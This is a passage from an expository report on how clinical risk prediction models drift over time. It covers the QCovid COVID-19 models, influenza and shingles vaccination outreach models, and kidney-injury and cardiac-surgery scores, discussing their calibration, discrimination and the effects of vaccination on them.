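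The team tested the model on 2.17 million patients from other practices. For deaths, Harrell's C, a version of the c-statistic for events that occur over time, was 0.93 in both men and women, and it was at least as high in May and June 2020, after the first peak. For hospital admissions in women, it fell from 0.85 to 0.78. Calibration for deaths also worsened in May and June, when the model predicted too few deaths among the people at highest risk. This was unexpected because the epidemic was receding. It may have occurred because the 60-day predictions drew on the first 60 days of the training period, which ended in late March, before most of the deaths. Resetting the baseline risk improved the fit.

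Clift and colleagues had warned that absolute risks would change with the infection rate and with social distancing, neither of which was an input to their model. They expected the ranking of people by risk to change less.

Kerr, Millington and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms*, summarise three independent tests of the original QCovid model, in England, Scotland and Wales, all with very good results. The English study, led by Vahé Nafilyan of the Office for National Statistics, covered only deaths. In Scotland, the C statistic was 0.81 for admissions and 0.95 for deaths in March and April 2020, and predicted risks were close to observed ones. Those two months fall within the model's training period, so the Scottish results show that the model worked for other people in the same wave but don't test it on a later one.

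The training data also included the effects of shielding. The government was already advising people with certain conditions to stay at home and avoid face-to-face contact. If this advice protected them, their conditions would look less dangerous in the data than they were, much as asthma did in the pneumonia records. Clift and colleagues acknowledge that the model may underestimate the risk for people who were shielding.

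### Extending the shielding list

In 2020 the shielding list had about 2.2 million people, chosen by diagnosis or by a doctor's judgement. In February 2021 NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national data systems, used the original QCovid to look for more people to add. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* gives two thresholds for the risk of catching the virus and dying: an absolute risk of 0.5%, and a relative risk of 10 compared with someone of the same age and sex without other risk factors. The people added to the list received advice to shield and priority for vaccination.

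Accounts differ on how many people were added to the Shielded Patient List. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death and hospital admission in adults* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2021) and *An external validation of the QCOVID3 risk prediction algorithm* (Lyons, Nafilyan and colleagues, 2023) both give 1.5 million. The second paper adds that about 800,000 of them received priority for vaccination. Other accounts give a total of 1.7 million, with 820,000 people aged 19 to 69 given priority. The 800,000 and the 820,000 are probably the same people. They make up only about half of the total because many of the others had already been offered a vaccine because of their age. The totals may differ because doctors could remove people from the list after reviewing them, which could make an early count higher than a later one, but this is a guess. The lower total is better supported,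 since both papers take it from NHS Digital's published data on the list.

The original QCovid was a reasonable choice for allocating first doses. Its training data came from an unvaccinated population, so its predictions approximated people's risk without vaccination, though at the infection levels of the first wave.

The relative threshold is harder to defend, because the benefit of a dose depends on absolute risk, and a younger person with a high relative risk may gain less from vaccination than a healthy person of 80. Clift and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old Black African man with type 2 diabetes, whose risk of catching the virus and dying within 90 days was 1 in 913. His risk is about 11 times that of a white man of the same age with no other risk factors, so he passes the relative threshold, but it is only about a fifth of the absolute threshold. NHS Digital seems to have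 accepted people who passed either threshold, because the list came to include women whose only notable risk factor was diabetes during a past pregnancy.

More people received advice to shield because their records were incomplete. If a record lacked ethnicity, NHS Digital assumed the ethnicity with the highest risk, and if it lacked body mass index, NHS Digital assumed a value of 31, which counts as obese. The model's developers had instead filled gaps in the training data with plausible values estimated from the rest of the record. NHS Digital introduced this distribution shift deliberately, to avoid missing anyone at high risk.

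### Separate models for unvaccinated and vaccinated people

The vaccination campaign was under way by the time NHS Digital extended the list, and doctors needed to know who would remain at risk after vaccination. The vaccine trials had enrolled too few frail older people, transplant recipients and patients on chemotherapy to show this. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues therefore replaced QCovid with two models. QCovid2 is for unvaccinated people and uses data from September 2020 to May 2021, with each person's follow-up ending on the day of their first dose. QCovid3 is for vaccinated people and uses data from 8 December 2020, the first day of vaccination in England, to 15 June 2021.

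Keeping the two groups apart avoids the retraining trap. QCovid3 starts following each person 14 days after a dose, to allow time for immunity to develop, and includes the number of doses as a predictor. It also includes the national rate of positive tests, averaged over the seven days before follow-up begins. The original model had no such input, so its predictions could not rise and fall with the epidemic. The infection rate at the start of follow-up averaged 21 per 100,000 people a day across the whole cohort, but 60 for those who later died of Covid-19.

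The cohort used to fit QCovid3 contained 6.95 million people, of whom 5.15 million had received two doses. There were 2,031 Covid-19 deaths in the cohort, 81 of them 14 days or more after a second dose. After adjustment for the other predictors, the rate of death following the second dose was 0.17 times the rate following the first. This ratio is not an estimate of vaccine effectiveness, which would require a comparison with unvaccinated people and a study designed for that purpose.

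In the QCovid3 validation data, the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 79% of deaths, compared with 76% for the original QCovid. This result is compatible with the invented campaign, which vaccinated only the high-risk group, because everyone in the QCovid3 cohort had been vaccinated. The 79% is therefore weak evidence of how the original QCovid, which had no information on vaccination, would have ranked a mixture of vaccinated and unvaccinated people in March 2021.

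The old model also influenced the new ones. From February 2021, the people QCovid had flagged were receiving advice to stay at home, but QCovid3 did not include shielding-list status as a predictor. If the advice reduced their infections, QCovid3 will underestimate the risk they would face without the advice.

### Tests in Scotland and Wales

Kerr and colleagues applied QCovid2 and QCovid3 to a random tenth of Scotland's adults, over the same months as QCovid3's training data. The models predicted about 3,200 hospital admissions, but 763 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.24. For deaths the ratio was 0.26.

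Vaccination cannot be the main reason the models predicted too many admissions, even though the country was halfway through a vaccination campaign. The ratio of observed to predicted admissions was 0.23 among unvaccinated people and 0.33 among vaccinated people. For deaths, the ratio was 0.34 among unvaccinated people and 0.13 among vaccinated people, so the models may also have understated how much the vaccines reduced deaths. Missing data don't explain the error either. Kerr and colleagues lacked information on several conditions and treatments and assumed that nobody had them, which should have made the predictions too low. They offer no explanation for the error, but they found that multiplying every prediction by a single number brought predictions close to observed rates in most risk groups.

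The paper concludes that the models would have been suitable for use in Scotland. That seems fair for deciding whom to contact first. But a doctor who offered a treatment to everyone above a fixed level of risk would have been using risk estimates about four times too high.

Discrimination is also weaker than the overall C statistic suggests. For admissions, C was 0.84 in the whole sample, but 0.73 among unvaccinated people and 0.72 among vaccinated people. Combining the two groups adds many comparisons between an unvaccinated person at higher risk and a vaccinated person at lower risk, which a model can rank correctly from vaccination status alone.

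Lyons and colleagues tested QCovid3 on 1.66 million vaccinated adults in Wales and found that it was well calibrated. The main exceptions were at the highest predicted risks, where it predicted slightly too many deaths and too few admissions. The table compares its discrimination in Wales with the developers' results in England.

| Harrell's C for QCovid3 | England | Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, one dose | 0.94 | 0.99 |
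| Deaths, two doses | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Admissions, one dose | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Admissions, two doses | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Discrimination was lower after two doses in both countries. The English figures for two doses are very uncertain because they are based on only 10 deaths and 7 admissions. The Welsh figure for admissions is based on 116 events and is the most reliable of the four.

The Welsh one-dose results probably overstate how well the models perform. They cover people who had received only one dose by the end of the study. Anyone who died of Covid-19 before a second dose was due stays in that group, while older people who survived mostly moved on to a second dose. The group therefore combines deaths, mainly among older people, with younger survivors still waiting for a second dose, and any model that includes age can distinguish the two. The real decline in performance between first and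 second doses is probably smaller than in the table.

Doctors could use the new models through an online tool, and completed 2,180 assessments with it in the first three months of 2022. *QCovid algorithm*, an official description by the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS Digital, says that the tool's absolute risks come from a period before new variants and later changes in immunity, so its main purpose is as a guide to relative risk. Relative risk may help people understand how they compare with others their age, but not decide whether a precaution is worth taking. As of April 2022 no further updates were planned, so the tool was in effect a locked model.

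### QCovid4 and the risk factors that changed

The developers built a fourth version for the period when Omicron was the dominant variant. The four versions cover different groups of people, which complicates comparisons between them.

| Version | Whose risk it predicts | Period of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original QCovid | All adults, before vaccines existed | January to April 2020 |
| QCovid2 | Unvaccinated adults | September 2020 to May 2021 |
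| QCovid3 | Adults at least 14 days after a dose | December 2020 to June 2021 |
| QCovid4 | Adults who have tested positive | Omicron period |

Hippisley-Cox and colleagues found that the relative risks for many predictors were broadly similar across the original model, QCovid2 and QCovid3. Among vaccinated people, the rate of death was 12.7 times as high for those with Down's syndrome as for comparable people without it, 8.1 times as high for people with a kidney transplant and 4.1 times as high for care home residents. QCovid3 leaves out some earlier factors, including asthma, type 1 diabetes, cerebral palsy and congenital heart disease, because their effects were small or statistically uncertain.

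The team also found no sign that a second dose changed the weight of any risk factor. But the study included only 81 deaths after a second dose, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Conditions that weaken the response to vaccination, for example, should matter more as doses accumulate.

QCovid4 kept most of the risk factors from earlier models. According to *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults*, the exceptions were residence (living in a care home or being homeless), asthma, rare lung conditions, cerebral palsy and congenital heart disease. The higher risks that earlier models showed for South Asian, Black African and Black Caribbean groups also did not persist.

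The change in ethnic differences may have little to do with Omicron. Ethnic differences were already not significant before Omicron in the separate model that Hippisley-Cox and colleagues fitted to vaccinated people who had tested positive. This suggests that much of the earlier difference came from who caught the virus, perhaps because of their jobs or crowded housing, rather than from how ill they became. A model restricted to infected people leaves out the risk of catching the virus. This does not explain the change for care homes, because their effect was similar in the two QCovid3 models. Something else must have changed there between mid-2021 and the Omicron period, such as boosters, earlier infections or the variant itself.

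The QCovid4 developers also tested older versions on the new data. QCovid4 was substantially better calibrated than QCovid2, which they attribute to widespread vaccination and to Omicron being less severe than the Alpha variant. QCovid4 also had a higher net benefit, a measure that credits a model for the high-risk people it finds and subtracts a penalty for false alarms.

They also compared discrimination with the original QCovid. This tested the original model after vaccination, but only on how well it ranks people who are already infected. The absolute risks it predicts include the chance of catching the virus, so a cohort of infected people can't fairly test them. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues had earlier compared the original model with QCovid2 in the second wave and found similar discrimination, but among unvaccinated people. The simplest test is still missing, and it would apply the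 original model unchanged to the general population before and after vaccination and report its calibration each time.

### Three years of unchanged models

Researchers built the Seek-COVER models at the start of the pandemic to predict hospital admission, respiratory failure and death. There were too few Covid-19 patients to train on, so they used people with influenza instead. In *PandemicPrediction*, Fridgeirsson and Reps applied the models, without updating them, to 4.2 million people in an American insurance database who had a Covid-19 diagnosis or a positive test, grouped by quarter from January 2020 to mid-2023.

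Discrimination was highest in the winter of 2020–21 and had fallen by about 0.07 by early 2023. The study reports calibration as the average gap between predicted and observed risk. At the start of 2020 this gap was about 0.25 for both admissions and respiratory failure, probably because 28% of people diagnosed in those months went into hospital, far more than in the influenza data. The gap was much smaller after that, with a median across the quarters of 0.025 for admissions and 0.003 for deaths.

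These later errors look small partly because the outcomes had become rare. In the second quarter of 2022, 1.8% of infected people went into hospital and 0.3% died. A model that predicted a 1.2% risk of death for that group would overstate the risk fourfold, but its average error would be only 0.9 percentage points. The median error for admissions, 2.5 percentage points, exceeds that quarter's admission rate, though the error in that quarter may have been lower. An observed-to-expected ratio for each quarter would have been more informative.

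Fridgeirsson and Reps suggest that continuous monitoring and occasional recalibration may be enough for such models, without full retraining, but they tested neither recalibration nor retraining. Recalibration could correct the level of the predictions, but it cannot improve the ranking, so it would not recover the lost 0.07. Retraining might not recover it either. If the infected people of 2023 were more alike in their risk than those of 2020, they would be harder to rank even with perfect weights. There is some evidence that the weights mattered. For respiratory failure, models that could draw on more diagnoses and drugs as predictors matched the simpler ones until late 2021 and then did better, which may mean that the pattern of illness had changed.

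The larger difficulty is that the study includes only infected people. In the general population,

risk of severe disease = chance of infection × chance of severe disease once infected

and the Seek-COVER test measures only the last term. Imagine a vaccine that completely prevents infection in 80% of the people who receive it and does nothing for the rest. Among vaccinated people, admissions fall by 80%. But those who do catch the virus become just as ill as before, so a study of infected people finds no drift. The opposite can also happen. When fewer people with mild symptoms take a test, the remaining cases are more severe on average, and the model seems to underestimate risk even though nobody's risk has changed. This may be part of the reason why the admission rate in the American data rose from 1.8% in spring 2022 to 3.2% in early 2023.

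This kind of model can help a doctor decide which infected patients should get an antiviral drug. It is less useful for deciding who should get a vaccine, because that decision also depends on who is likely to become infected.

### A tool with a moving baseline

Developers can build the changing level of risk into a model before its predictions go wrong. Swinnerton, Fillmore and colleagues (2025) did this for vaccinated American veterans in *Leveraging near-real-time patient and population data to incorporate fluctuating risk*. Their model predicts the chance that an infection will become severe, using 24 clinical predictors and a "rolling risk", the share of recent infections that became severe, calculated over a 30-day window. That share varied between 5% and 25% during the study, so a fixed baseline would often have been far off.

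The team developed the model on 165,303 infections from July 2021 to August 2022 and tested it on 51,587 from the following year. For the test, they moved the 30-day window back by 28 days because it can take that long to learn whether an infection has become severe, and a clinic using the tool would face the same delay. The AUROC was 0.88 in the development data and 0.85 in the later year. The team calls this a prospective validation because they fixed the model before testing it on later patients, but the test used existing records and did not take place in clinics.

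Adding the rolling risk worked better than adding the dominant variant as a predictor or fitting a separate model for each variant. It is also more practical because it responds to changes in severity whatever their cause, without anyone first having to identify a new variant. But it adjusts only the overall level of predicted risk. If a new variant were more dangerous for people with kidney disease and less dangerous for everyone else, the rolling risk would not reveal that difference.

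Swinnerton and colleagues wanted to predict risk without treatment, so they excluded everyone who had taken an antiviral pill, about 15% of infections. This exclusion has the same weakness as fitting a model only to unvaccinated people. Among patients with a predicted risk above 3%, severe disease was about a quarter as common in those who took antivirals. Some of that difference probably arose because patients who were already severely ill when a doctor first saw them were too late for the pills and so counted as untreated. The team reviewed a sample of patient charts to allow for this in a second analysis.

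Two other tools take vaccination into account but offer less evidence about drift. *Development of a prediction model for 30-day COVID-19 hospitalization and death* used vaccination and treatment as predictors for 198,174 veterans infected between March 2022 and March 2023. The AUROC ranged from 0.80 for hospital admission to 0.91 for death, but the test patients came from the same thirteen months as the training patients. *A Calculator for COVID-19 Severity Prediction Based on Patient Risk Factors* includes the number of vaccine doses and relies mostly on data from before Omicron. Its developers expected Omicron to lower absolute risks but leave the ranking of patients much the same. The Seek-COVER results suggest they were roughly right, though with some loss of discrimination.

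### Changes that happened together

Vaccination was one of several changes between 2020 and 2023 that influenced who became severely ill. Each affected the chance of infection, the chance of severe disease once infected, or both.

| Change | Chance of infection | Chance of severe disease once infected |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Lower, at least for a time | Lower |
| Earlier infection | Lower, at least for a time | Lower |
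| Omicron replaces earlier variants | Higher | Lower |
| Antiviral drugs | Little change | Lower |
| Shielding | Lower | Little change |
| Less testing | Looks lower | Looks higher |

Vaccination and earlier infection can both lower the observed-to-expected ratio in the same pattern, so a fall in the ratio is not enough to separate their effects. Good records of past infections would help, but they don't exist for the first wave, when few people could get a test. In the QCovid3 cohort, only 6% had a positive test on record before vaccination, and the share actually infected was presumably higher. The QCovid3 model did not include the virus variant because the data were incomplete.

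Some of these changes also caused others. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues note that vaccination may have changed people's behaviour, and so their exposure, more in some groups than in others. Swinnerton and colleagues argue that the first vaccines drove the evolution of the variants that replaced the original virus. If so, vaccination indirectly caused part of Omicron's effect on the models.

Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same weeks removes some of the confounding, since both groups face the same variants and testing rules. The Scottish study comes closest to this, and its similar ratios for admissions in the two groups are the best evidence that a model can be badly calibrated during a vaccination campaign for reasons other than vaccination. The comparison becomes less reliable as a campaign proceeds. By June 2021 most older people in Britain had received the vaccine,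 so those still unvaccinated were mainly younger adults waiting their turn and older people who had declined it or had been too ill to receive it.

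## Influenza and shingles outreach: trials and a test on later data

The QCovid models predicted who would become severely ill. A health service that promotes a vaccine with letters and phone calls also needs to know who will go unvaccinated unless somebody contacts them, which takes a different kind of model that predicts non-vaccination. Rising coverage makes both kinds of model out of date, but in different ways.

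In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, each has a 5% risk of severe influenza without the vaccine, and the vaccine is 50% effective. If coverage rises from 40% to 70%, the average risk falls from 4% to 3.25%, and the number of unvaccinated people falls from 600 to 300. A model of current risk that was correct before the change now predicts 23% too many cases. A model of non-vaccination predicts twice as many unvaccinated people as there are. A model of unvaccinated risk is still correct, but there are only half as many unvaccinated people to check it on.

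Refitting a non-vaccination model on recent data is mostly safe, because the service wants to know who lacks the vaccine now. With a model of illness, refitting on the same data can lead to the retraining trap.

### A model fitted to unvaccinated patients

Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, and the Israeli company Medial EarlySign developed a model that avoids the problem by including people only for seasons in which they were not vaccinated. *Prediction of Influenza Complications* (Wolk, Lanyado and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which was built from records covering October 2008 to January 2018, when vaccination coverage was between 33% and 37%. The data included 604,389 unvaccinated people, with an average of nearly four seasons each.

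The model predicts the chance that someone will have influenza and then, within three months, a complication such as pneumonia, a hospital or emergency visit, or death. Its AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.694 for a model limited to age, sex and the kinds of illness on official lists of risk factors, and 0.588 for age and sex alone. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the people who have no complication, the full model finds 33% of the complications and the list-based model finds 18%. Medial's version with fewer predictors did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.783.

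Most of the influenza cases in these figures were not confirmed by a laboratory test. Over ten years the records held about 25,000 positive tests and 1.3 million episodes counted because of a diagnosis code for an influenza-like illness or a prescription for the antiviral Tamiflu. Wolk and colleagues acknowledge that the score partly reflects general frailty. Because the vaccine prevents only real influenza, multiplying the model's predictions by the vaccine's effectiveness would overstate the benefit of a dose, and a successful campaign would lower the recorded outcome by less than it lowers influenza.

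When the team trained a model on vaccinated and unvaccinated people together, it did worse than the model trained only on unvaccinated people, even on a test group that contained both. So in this case leaving out the vaccinated did not reduce accuracy, at least while about two thirds of patients were unvaccinated.

The paper does not include a test on a later season. The team divided patients at random into training, test and validation sets, all drawn from the same ten years. They write that the model still has to perform well over time and in other organisations, and that anyone using it for future seasons would have to estimate the seasonal variables.

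### Four trials of messages and alerts

Geisinger used Medial's algorithm to choose patients for four randomised trials. *Encouraging Flu Vaccination Among High-Risk Patients Identified by ML* describes the first, for adults in the top 10% of predicted risk. One group got only the usual vaccination campaign. The others also got a letter, text or portal message telling them they were at high risk. Some of these messages added that the information came from their medical records, or from an algorithm that had analysed the records.

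| Season | Patients | Groups | When the trial counted vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Top 10% of risk, about 56,000 expected | No message; three high-risk messages | To the end of May |
| 2021–22 | Top 10% of risk, 45,061 | No message; plain reminder; three high-risk messages | Two weeks after the last message |
| 2022–23 | Top 11–20% of risk, 40,671 | No message; plain reminder; three high-risk messages | Within six weeks |
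| 2022–23 | Top 20% of risk with a clinic visit, 80,452 | Standard alert to the clinician; two high-risk alerts | At the visit |

Unlike the first trial, the second could separate the effect of learning one's risk from the effect of hearing from the health system, because one group received a reminder that did not mention risk. The second trial's registration, which Syfrah (2021) reproduces, also shows that the explanations became more specific and listed the main factors behind each patient's score.

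Telling patients that they were at high risk raised vaccination in both of the first two trials. According to interim data in a later Geisinger protocol, also telling them how the health system knew this did not raise it further. Geisinger's *Nudging Flu Vaccination in Patients at Moderately High Risk for Flu*, which describes the third trial, reports that messages with risk information worked best for people in the top 4–10% of risk and less well for the top 3%. It describes the overall increase as significant but does not give its size. The third trial tested the same approach on the next tenth of patients by risk.

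The fourth trial, Geisinger's *High-risk Influenza Vaccine Alert*, targeted clinicians, on the premise that many patients go unvaccinated because no doctor or nurse recommends the vaccine. When an eligible patient came in, the clinician saw either the standard alert or a more prominent one that gave the patient's level of risk, such as "top 3%". For some patients, the prominent alert also listed the three factors that contributed most to that risk, according to the registration on Syfrah (2022). The investigators expected the prominent alerts to increase vaccination.

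The response was weaker in the top 3%, and neither kind of model predicts how much a message changes a person's chance of getting vaccinated. The expected number of cases a message prevents is that change multiplied by the person's unvaccinated risk and the vaccine's effectiveness. Suppose a message raises vaccination by one percentage point among people with a 5% risk, and by three points among people with a 3% risk. If the vaccine is 50% effective, 100,000 messages would prevent 25 cases in the first group and 45 in the second, but ranking people by risk alone would send the messages to the first group.

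The first trial provides no evidence that the messages reduced influenza. Syfrah (2020) reproduces the investigators' statement that there were too few cases in 2020–21 to detect any difference in diagnoses or complications. The trial would probably not have detected a difference in an ordinary winter either. Geisinger designed it to detect a rise in vaccination from 55% to 57% and a fall in diagnosed influenza from 3.9% to 3.1%. With a vaccine that is 50% effective, coverage would have to rise from 55% to about 85% for influenza to fall that far.

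A rise of two percentage points in coverage would also be too small to affect the model noticeably, as with the reminder letters in the worked example. Phone calls may do more. In the autumn and winter of 2018–19, nurses and medical assistants at Kaiser Permanente Washington, another American health system, called the highest-risk members who were still unvaccinated. On any given day, these members were 1.8 times as likely to get vaccinated as they would have been without the programme, or one extra vaccination for every 5.8 people contacted. This non-randomised study compared the change from the previous season in the area that made the calls with the change in an area that did not, so anything else that changed in only one of the areas would distort the estimate. If the estimate is right, coverage among the people contacted rose by about 17 percentage points. A vaccine that is 50% effective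 would then cut their average risk by roughly a tenth, which a large health system might notice in its calibration figures.

All of these studies test whether outreach works, not whether the model stays accurate. Patients can respond to a message about high risk even if the score behind it is wrong. A test of accuracy would compare predicted and observed complications each season. Kaiser Permanente Washington checked its score, a general measure of the chance of hospital admission, against admissions for acute respiratory illness in the winter before the calls. The c-statistic was 0.83 among members aged 50 and over. But this check covered one winter and included both vaccinated and unvaccinated members, so it tested how well the score predicted current risk.

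Geisinger's trials would suit such a test. The patients who received no message show what happens without outreach, so comparing their observed-to-expected ratio with that of the patients who were messaged would measure the feedback directly. The winter of 2020–21 would have been a poor starting point, because a model fitted to 2008–2018 must have predicted far too many cases that winter, a severe prevalence shift. The shift need not have affected which patients were chosen, because Geisinger contacted a fixed percentage.

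### Who is left among the unvaccinated

A model fitted only to unvaccinated people can still be misleading if those people differ from everyone else. Vaccinated people are often healthier to begin with, partly because very frail people may not get to a clinic. This healthy vaccinee effect makes vaccines look better than they are. The opposite can happen when doctors take particular care to vaccinate their sickest patients.

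In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with identical records, half are sturdy, with an unvaccinated risk of 2%, and half are frail, with a risk of 8%, so the average is 5%. The vaccine halves each person's risk.

| | 35% coverage | 80% coverage, sturdy people favoured | 80% coverage, frail people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage among the sturdy | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Coverage among the frail | 30% | 70% | 90% |
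| Number unvaccinated | 6,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average risk of the unvaccinated | 5.2% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Apparent vaccine effectiveness | 56% | 64% | 23% |

At 35% coverage, about the level in Geisinger's training data, a model fitted to the unvaccinated predicts a risk of 5.2%, close to the true average of 5%. At 80% coverage, a refitted model predicts 6.5% or 3.5%, depending on who gets vaccinated, although no one's risk without vaccination has changed. Checking the old model on the remaining unvaccinated people would also be misleading. It would seem to predict too few cases in the 6.5% scenario and too many in the 3.5% scenario, even though it would still be nearly right for the whole population.

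This is a concept shift among the unvaccinated, because people with the same recorded characteristics now have a different average risk. It would be a covariate shift if the records showed frailty.

Wolk and colleagues tried to adjust for recorded differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. They fitted a second model to predict who gets vaccinated, and used it to give more weight to unvaccinated people who resemble the vaccinated. An unvaccinated person whose estimated chance of vaccination is p counts as 1 / (1 − p) people, so someone with an 80% chance counts as five. In their results table, weighting changes the AUROC only from 0.786 to 0.789. Also correcting for complications unrelated to influenza brings it to 0.761. (The paper's text gives 0.786 as the weighted result, but the difference is trivial.) The small change from weighting suggests that the first model ranks the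 kinds of people who usually get vaccinated about as well as it ranks others, as far as the recorded characteristics go. Weighting can't adjust for frailty that the records don't show.

The method also becomes less reliable as coverage rises. If 95% of a group gets vaccinated, each unvaccinated patient counts as 20 people, so the estimate for the whole group depends on what happens to a few patients. The model of who gets vaccinated had an AUROC of 0.869, so vaccination was already quite predictable when only about a third of patients were vaccinated.

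Incomplete vaccination records add to the problem, because a patient vaccinated at a pharmacy may appear unvaccinated in the health system's records. If the records miss a quarter of vaccinations, 12% of the people who seem unvaccinated have had the vaccine when coverage is 35%, and half have when coverage is 80%. At the higher coverage, the model is again learning from outcomes that the vaccine has improved.

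Researchers who study a vaccine's effects can sometimes avoid comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated people. In *Recombinant shingles vaccination and the risk of cardiovascular events*, Corsi-Zuelli, Li and colleagues used the rapid US switch from an older shingles vaccine to a newer one to compare people vaccinated just before the switch with people vaccinated just after it. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Recombinant shingles vaccine linked to lower cardiovascular disease risk* (2026) reports that the burden of cardiovascular disease over seven years was 9% lower with the newer vaccine. Everyone in the comparison had chosen to get vaccinated, which removes most of the healthy vaccinee effect. Developers of a model for unvaccinated risk can't use this design, because they need outcomes for people who received no vaccine.

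### Predicting who stays unvaccinated

A 2026 study of shingles vaccination by Costa and colleagues, published in *Vaccine*, tested the other kind of model and did use later data. AMJ's *Shingles Vaccine Non-vaccination Remains Common in U.S. Adults* summarises the study. In a national survey, the share of Americans aged 50 and over who had not had a shingles vaccine fell from 73.7% in 2019 to 56.1% in 2024. The researchers fitted a logistic regression and a more flexible machine-learning model to the answers of 79,245 people surveyed from 2019 to 2023, then tested both on 17,418 people surveyed in 2024.

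The models ranked people moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.764 for logistic regression and 0.771 for machine learning. Both overestimated non-vaccination in 2024, though their calibration slopes stayed close to 1. The more flexible machine learning model did not protect against drift, which is unsurprising because it was trained on the same years and the same 15 predictors.

A downward prevalence shift produces predictions that are too high with a slope near 1, and lowering the intercept would correct most of the error. But non-vaccination in 2024 ranged from 71.4% among people in their fifties to 44.6% among those aged 65 and over. If uptake had risen mainly in one age group, a single correction would leave the predictions too high for that group and too low for the others, and the overall slope might not reveal this because it is an average.

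Fitting the models only to 2022 and 2023 gave similar discrimination and much less overprediction, because non-vaccination in those years was closer to its 2024 level. If non-vaccination fell steadily, it averaged about 66.7% over 2019–2023 and 61.4% over 2022–2023. A model that reproduces the average of its training years would then overpredict non-vaccination in 2024 by about 10.6 percentage points with the longer period and 5.3 points with the shorter one. Using only recent data roughly halves the error in this example but doesn't eliminate it, because even the previous year's figures are out of date when uptake is rising.

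The importance of the error depends on how a clinic uses the predictions. A clinic that can phone only 200 people can call those with the highest predictions and ignore the overestimate. But if it were ordering doses for 1,000 patients, it would, by the same arithmetic, plan for 667 unvaccinated people and find 561.

The direction of the drift was also easy to foresee. People who have had a shingles vaccine stay vaccinated, so non-vaccination tends to fall while the programme continues, apart from the new 50-year-olds who become eligible each year. Influenza vaccination, by contrast, starts again from zero every autumn. Influenza coverage at Geisinger stayed within four percentage points over about a decade, so a non-vaccination model there would have been exposed to much less drift of this kind.

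But retraining can also cause problems for models that predict who will not get vaccinated, because influenza vaccination is annual. Suppose some patients get the vaccine only because a nurse calls them each October. A model refitted to data from those years predicts that they will get vaccinated, so the clinic stops calling them and they go unvaccinated. To prevent this, the clinic can record whom it called and predict what each person would do without a call. It can learn this only from people it did not call, such as a control group like the one in Geisinger's trials.

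## Hospital and surgical models followed over time

Researchers have tested most of the vaccination models on only a season or two of later data. Hospital and surgical models have longer histories, and several research teams have tested one on each later year's data without changing its formula. Discrimination held up in nearly all of these studies, but calibration deteriorated badly in some and hardly at all in others.

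### Kidney injury among American veterans

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) compared types of model using data from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They used admissions from 2003 to build seven models that predict kidney injury beginning during a hospital stay. The methods included logistic regression, random forests (which average the results of many decision trees) and neural networks. The team then applied each model, unchanged, to admissions from the next nine years.

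All seven models kept their discrimination, with a c-statistic of roughly 0.75 according to the summary in Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 review, but their calibration worsened because they predicted too many cases. Over the same period, the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. If nothing else had changed, a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have ended with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% would then have had a real risk of about 8%, a modest error after nine years without maintenance.

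By 2012, however, patients were older, more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, and they took more medicines. A model that includes these as risk factors predicts higher risk as they become more common, so predicted risk could have been rising while actual risk fell.

The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues link it to the falling incidence, and they link the differences between methods to changes in how strongly the predictors were associated with kidney injury. The evidence for both links is that the changes happened at the same time. This evidence is convincing for incidence but weaker for the associations, because many things changed over nine years. Neither link explains why kidney injury became less common.

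Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) repeated their analysis for deaths within 30 days of admission. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, they fitted seven models to admissions from 2006 and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination was again stable. The neural network stayed well calibrated, but calibration worsened in the other six models.

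Machine learning models do not always drift less than regression models. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers both outcomes, reports that L2-penalised logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest when predicting deaths. L2 penalisation shrinks a model's weights towards zero to avoid fitting quirks in the training data. The L2-penalised model, the random forest and the neural network were also less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients.

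This fits the theory of covariate shift, in which a change in the mix of patients exposes a model's errors about kinds of patient that used to be rare. A method that makes fewer of those errors should lose less accuracy as the mix changes. No method can protect a model when everyone's risk falls in a way its predictors don't record.

### EuroSCORE and safer heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, a review of cardiac risk scores, its developers built it in 1999 from 14,781 patients at 128 centres in eight European countries and produced a logistic version from the same data in 2003. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, followed the logistic version through 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011.

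| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Operations that were only a coronary bypass | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, as published | 0.76 | 0.37 |

By the end, the model predicted 76 deaths per 1,000 operations, but the observed rate was 28 per 1,000. The fall in deaths alone would have lowered the ratio of observed to predicted deaths to 0.50, and the rise in predicted risk lowered it further, to 0.37. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no lasting decline.

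The average score rose by more than a third, whereas a pure prevalence shift would have lowered it a little, because patients who die tend to have high scores. Surgeons were operating on patients whose recorded characteristics suggested they were sicker, yet fewer of them died, so the risk for a given set of characteristics had fallen by about half.

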